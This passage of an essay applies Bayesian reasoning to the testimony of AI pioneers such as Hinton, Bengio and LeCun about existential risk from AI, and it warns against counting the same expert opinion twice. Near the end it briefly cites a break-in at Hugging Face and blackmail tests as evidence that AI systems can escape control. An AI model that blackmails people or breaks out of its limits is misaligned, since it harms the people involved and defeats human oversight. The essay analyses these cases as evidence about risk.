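- Bengio's has a ratio of 1.2 once the listener has the other two. He got the argument from Russell, but he looked hard for a flaw in it.
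- LeCun would have dismissed the claim with a probability of 80% if it were false and 60% if it were true, since he had an employer and a research programme that the dismissal suited. That makes a ratio of 0.75.

Without LeCun, the odds are

$$\frac{1}{4} \times 2 \times 1.5 \times 1.2 = \frac{3.6}{4},$$

which is a probability of 47%. With him they fall to 2.7 to 4, or 40%. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

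| What changes | Without LeCun | With LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 40% |
| The listener starts at 5% | 16% | 12% |
| The listener starts at 50% | 78% | 73% |
| Hinton and Bengio merely echo Russell (ratio of 1 each) | 33% | 27% |
| All three are independent (ratio of 2 each) | 67% | 60% |
| LeCun's dismissal is twice as likely if the claim is false (ratio of 0.5) | 47% | 31% |

The listener's starting point matters most by far. The pioneers can't supply it, because it depends on what the listener already thinks of the arguments or of the field's overall opinion. The second most important factor is how far Hinton and Bengio are echoing Russell. LeCun's dissent matters less than either on the gentler reading, but on the harsher one it cancels more than half of what the three warnings added.

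Nick Frosst, another dissenter close to Hinton, was his first employee at Google Brain in Toronto and later co-founded Cohere, which builds language models for businesses. Frosst told Toronto Life that such models only predict the next word and "don't have the potential to go rogue". His view resembles part of LeCun's and suits his company, so his testimony should be treated as Bengio's was. A likelihood ratio of 0.9 lowers the 40% to 38%.

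None of these percentages is a probability of catastrophe, which would require several other things to go wrong. The testimony is also less precise as evidence about catastrophe, since Bengio would have spoken out at a risk of 1%. A reader of AI Impacts raised this problem about arguments from expert opinion in general. Researchers who put the risk at 5% support the view that catastrophe is possible, but most of the disputes this reader had come across were about whether the risk is under 20% or over 50%. The 2023 warnings are almost no help in settling those disputes.

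### Counting the same opinion twice

Hinton's own estimate of the existential risk is above 50%, and his figure of 10 to 20% allows for the opinions of everybody he knows. Suppose he knows only two people. One is Bengio, who in 2023 "got around, like, 20 percent", as quoted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. The other is a colleague who says 5%. Averaging Hinton's lower figure with theirs would count their opinions twice.

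Hinton's own estimate is 50%, the other two are 20% and 5%, and the average is 25%. If Hinton consults the other two, adopts that average and reports 25%, somebody compiling a list will record 25%, 20% and 5%, which average 16.7%. The result has dropped by a third, although nobody has learned anything new. Hinton's own reading of the evidence now has a weight of one ninth instead of the one third it should have had, and each of the others has four ninths.

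The problem is worse if Bengio's 20% was also an adjusted estimate, which it may have been. In his August 2023 essay, Bengio recommended aggregating all views, including those one disagrees with, as long as they fit the facts and logic. That is good advice for someone making up their own mind, but if everyone on a list has followed it, whoever averages their estimates is averaging numbers that already combine other people's views.

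The collection that quotes Bengio is on the website of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. It gives Hinton's higher figure, so it avoids this mistake. But it lists Jan Leike, who used to co-lead an alignment team at OpenAI, as putting the risk between 10 and 90%. That range was his interviewer's guess, and Leike said it was probably the one he would give too. Everyone quoted in the collection also signed the extinction statement, so adding the quotations to the signatures would count the same people twice.

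The website itself includes a caveat about such numbers. One person may say 50% because they think the problem can't be solved, and another because they think people could solve it but won't bother. An average of the two would be hard to interpret even if their estimates were independent.

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that in September 2026, after the researcher's warning, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk "seems a not unreasonable estimate". It noted that he was echoing a comment from someone at Anthropic. Agreeing that a figure is not unreasonable commits a person to very little, so listing "Hinton, 10%" beneath the Anthropic figure would count his agreement as a second estimate.

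### Two published attempts at an answer

In 2015 Scott Alexander published *AI Researchers On AI Risk* on Slate Star Codex, in response to journalists who kept writing that celebrities feared AI but real experts didn't, and who kept quoting the same few sceptics, including LeCun. It lists twelve worried researchers, among them Russell, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton and, from earlier generations, Turing and Good. Alexander included only researchers who were prestigious, worked in AI, and had made several strong statements about a near-term "singularity", an extreme risk, or both. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, shared the list with readers of the Future of Life Institute's website.

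The list refutes the claim that no real expert worries, since a handful of names is enough for that. It is less useful as a count because the entries are not all independent. Russell's entry credits the argument to Omohundro and Bostrom, and Omohundro has his own entry. Jürgen Schmidhuber, asked about the danger, said that Russell's concerns "seem reasonable". Good had worked with Turing, and Legg took his doctorate at a Swiss institute where Marcus Hutter, also on the list, had worked.

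The twelve don't share one worry, either. Hans Moravec expected machines to end human dominance and rather looked forward to it. David McAllester thought the early stages of human-level AI would be safe and would give people time to prepare for the later ones, which is not far from what LeCun believes. (Andy Matuschak, in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, at least puts the warning in his title.)

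Katja Grace of AI Impacts made the best reply two years later, in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (2017). She agreed that such quotations show the worry is no longer fringe, but noted that readers of a list don't know how many researchers there are in total, or how prominent the listed ones are. Twelve worried researchers out of fifteen would mean something very different from twelve out of several thousand. Her surveys supplied the missing number. Russell, Legg and McAllester, who were on the earlier list, also signed the 2023 statement.

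The second attempt followed Hinton's Nobel Prize in October 2024, when a LessWrong user asked the forum *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?* The user had changed their mind very little because of Hinton or LeCun, and guessed that people cited Hinton only to win over the public and the powerful. Most respondents more or less agreed. One said that Hinton's concern is stronger evidence that the worry "isn't silly" than that it is correct. It is hard to dismiss the people who worry as thinking AI is magic, or as talking up their own investments, when Hinton is one of them. Another respondent thought the case Hinton had made in public amounted to saying that it might go badly if people built something much smarter than themselves without knowing how to control it.

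The best reply to that came from a commenter who pointed out that Hinton had made more specific arguments, about copying and backpropagation. Most people can follow the argument about copying, but few can judge the one about backpropagation. Hinton spent decades looking for an alternative to backpropagation, so his opinion on it is worth having even for a well-read forum user, and calling it "outreach" dismisses it too quickly.

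### Three listeners

The forum user and the people who agreed with the post were right to be unmoved, but that doesn't mean everyone should be equally unmoved, because how much a listener should learn from a warning depends on what they believed before hearing it.

Someone who had dismissed the subject might be 90% sure that it is nonsense and carries no risk, and give 10% to the view that it is serious and carries a 20% risk. He would then put the overall risk at 2%. He might also think there was a 1% chance that Hinton and Bengio would both endorse the worry if it were nonsense, and a 30% chance if it were serious. In 1,000 such situations, the worry would be nonsense in 900, with 9 double endorsements, and serious in 100, with 30. After hearing that both endorse it, he should therefore put the chance that it is serious at 30 in 39, or 77%, and the overall risk at about 15%.

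That is a large change, and it hardly depends on where the two men got their arguments. The listener wrongly thought that no competent person could examine the worry and accept it, and a competent person who took it from a book disproves that just as well. According to Toronto Life, Duvenaud remembers people dismissing the signatories of early 2023 as "a bunch of weird nerds". Hinton was harder to dismiss. But the listener has learned nothing about how big the risk is if the subject is serious, so his estimate of that stays at 20%.

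A second listener trusts experts and hasn't studied the arguments. The calculation about LeCun was for her, since a rule of believing experts covers him as well, and miscounting the experts would mislead her the most. The surveys are a better starting point for her than the interviews, and she can then adjust her estimate up or down based on what the pioneers say.

The third has read Russell and Bostrom, and LeCun's replies, and can judge most of the steps. Once she has weighed the argument, most of the testimony gives her no further evidence. Hinton described his own belief as only intellectual, telling the New Statesman, "Emotionally, I don't believe what I'm saying". If so, his conviction comes from reasons he has stated, not from an expert's hunch that she would have to take on trust. His percentages are an exception, because he calls them gut feelings.

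Bengio's testimony still counts for her mainly because he was looking for mistakes and might have caught one she missed. If that is worth a likelihood ratio of 1.2, her estimate rises from 20% to 23%. The same goes for LeCun. She has read his reasons too, so she can't lower her estimate of the control claim again because he is famous.

MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* takes the side of this third listener. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni had polled his colleagues and presented the results as a refutation of Bostrom. The article replies that he had not addressed the explanation of the danger that made Bostrom's *Superintelligence* influential. That objection is fair for readers who can assess the explanation. Other readers can sensibly ask for a poll, and their only difficulty is interpreting it.

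### What later evidence has replaced

In early 2023, outsiders could learn something about where language models were going from Hinton's warning. One LessWrong commenter wondered if Hinton had seen unreleased systems at Google, and Hinton did tell The Spectator that Google had chatbots for quite a long time before it released any. Access to such systems would have given him private information. By late 2026 anyone can use far stronger systems than the ones he could have seen, so that information no longer adds much.

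Some invented numbers show how this works. Let the timing claim be that human-level AI is near, and suppose that language models would then have an 80% chance of improving quickly for the next three years, against 30% if the claim is false. In 2023 nobody knows whether they will. An insider with a feel for the technology sounds the alarm with a probability of 60% if the rapid progress is coming and 20% if it isn't. His alarm then has a probability of

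$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.52$$

if the claim is true and, by the same sum, 0.32 if it is false. The ratio is about 1.6, so his alarm is mild evidence.

Three years later, everyone has seen the rapid progress happen. Its likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, so a listener who started at 50% should now be at 73%. The insider's alarm adds nothing further, because it was evidence only as a sign of the progress to come. Multiplying by its ratio of 1.6 as well would give 81%, but that would count the same evidence twice.

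Real testimony is rarely that tidy, and the four claims have fared differently. The surprise that Hinton and Bengio felt at ChatGPT is nearly used up as evidence for the timing claim. A listener who knows what models have done since, in mathematics for instance, has something better. (If anything, the progress now vouches for the two men, which matters for whatever they say next.)

The later record replaces less of the testimony about capability. It shows machines catching up with people and in places overtaking them, but it doesn't settle whether digital systems will go far beyond the brain in all areas. Hinton's failed attempt to make a brainlike system learn well is still relevant to that question, and few people could repeat the attempt.

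The break-in at Hugging Face and the blackmail tests are public evidence about control, and Hinton himself now argues from tests of that kind. A listener who has read the reports should weigh them directly and give his retelling almost no additional weight. But those systems were not superhuman, so the claim that control gets harder as machines improve still rests on argument and on the opinions of people who mostly learned the argument from one another. Nothing has happened that could replace testimony about catastrophe, the subject on which testimony was always weakest.
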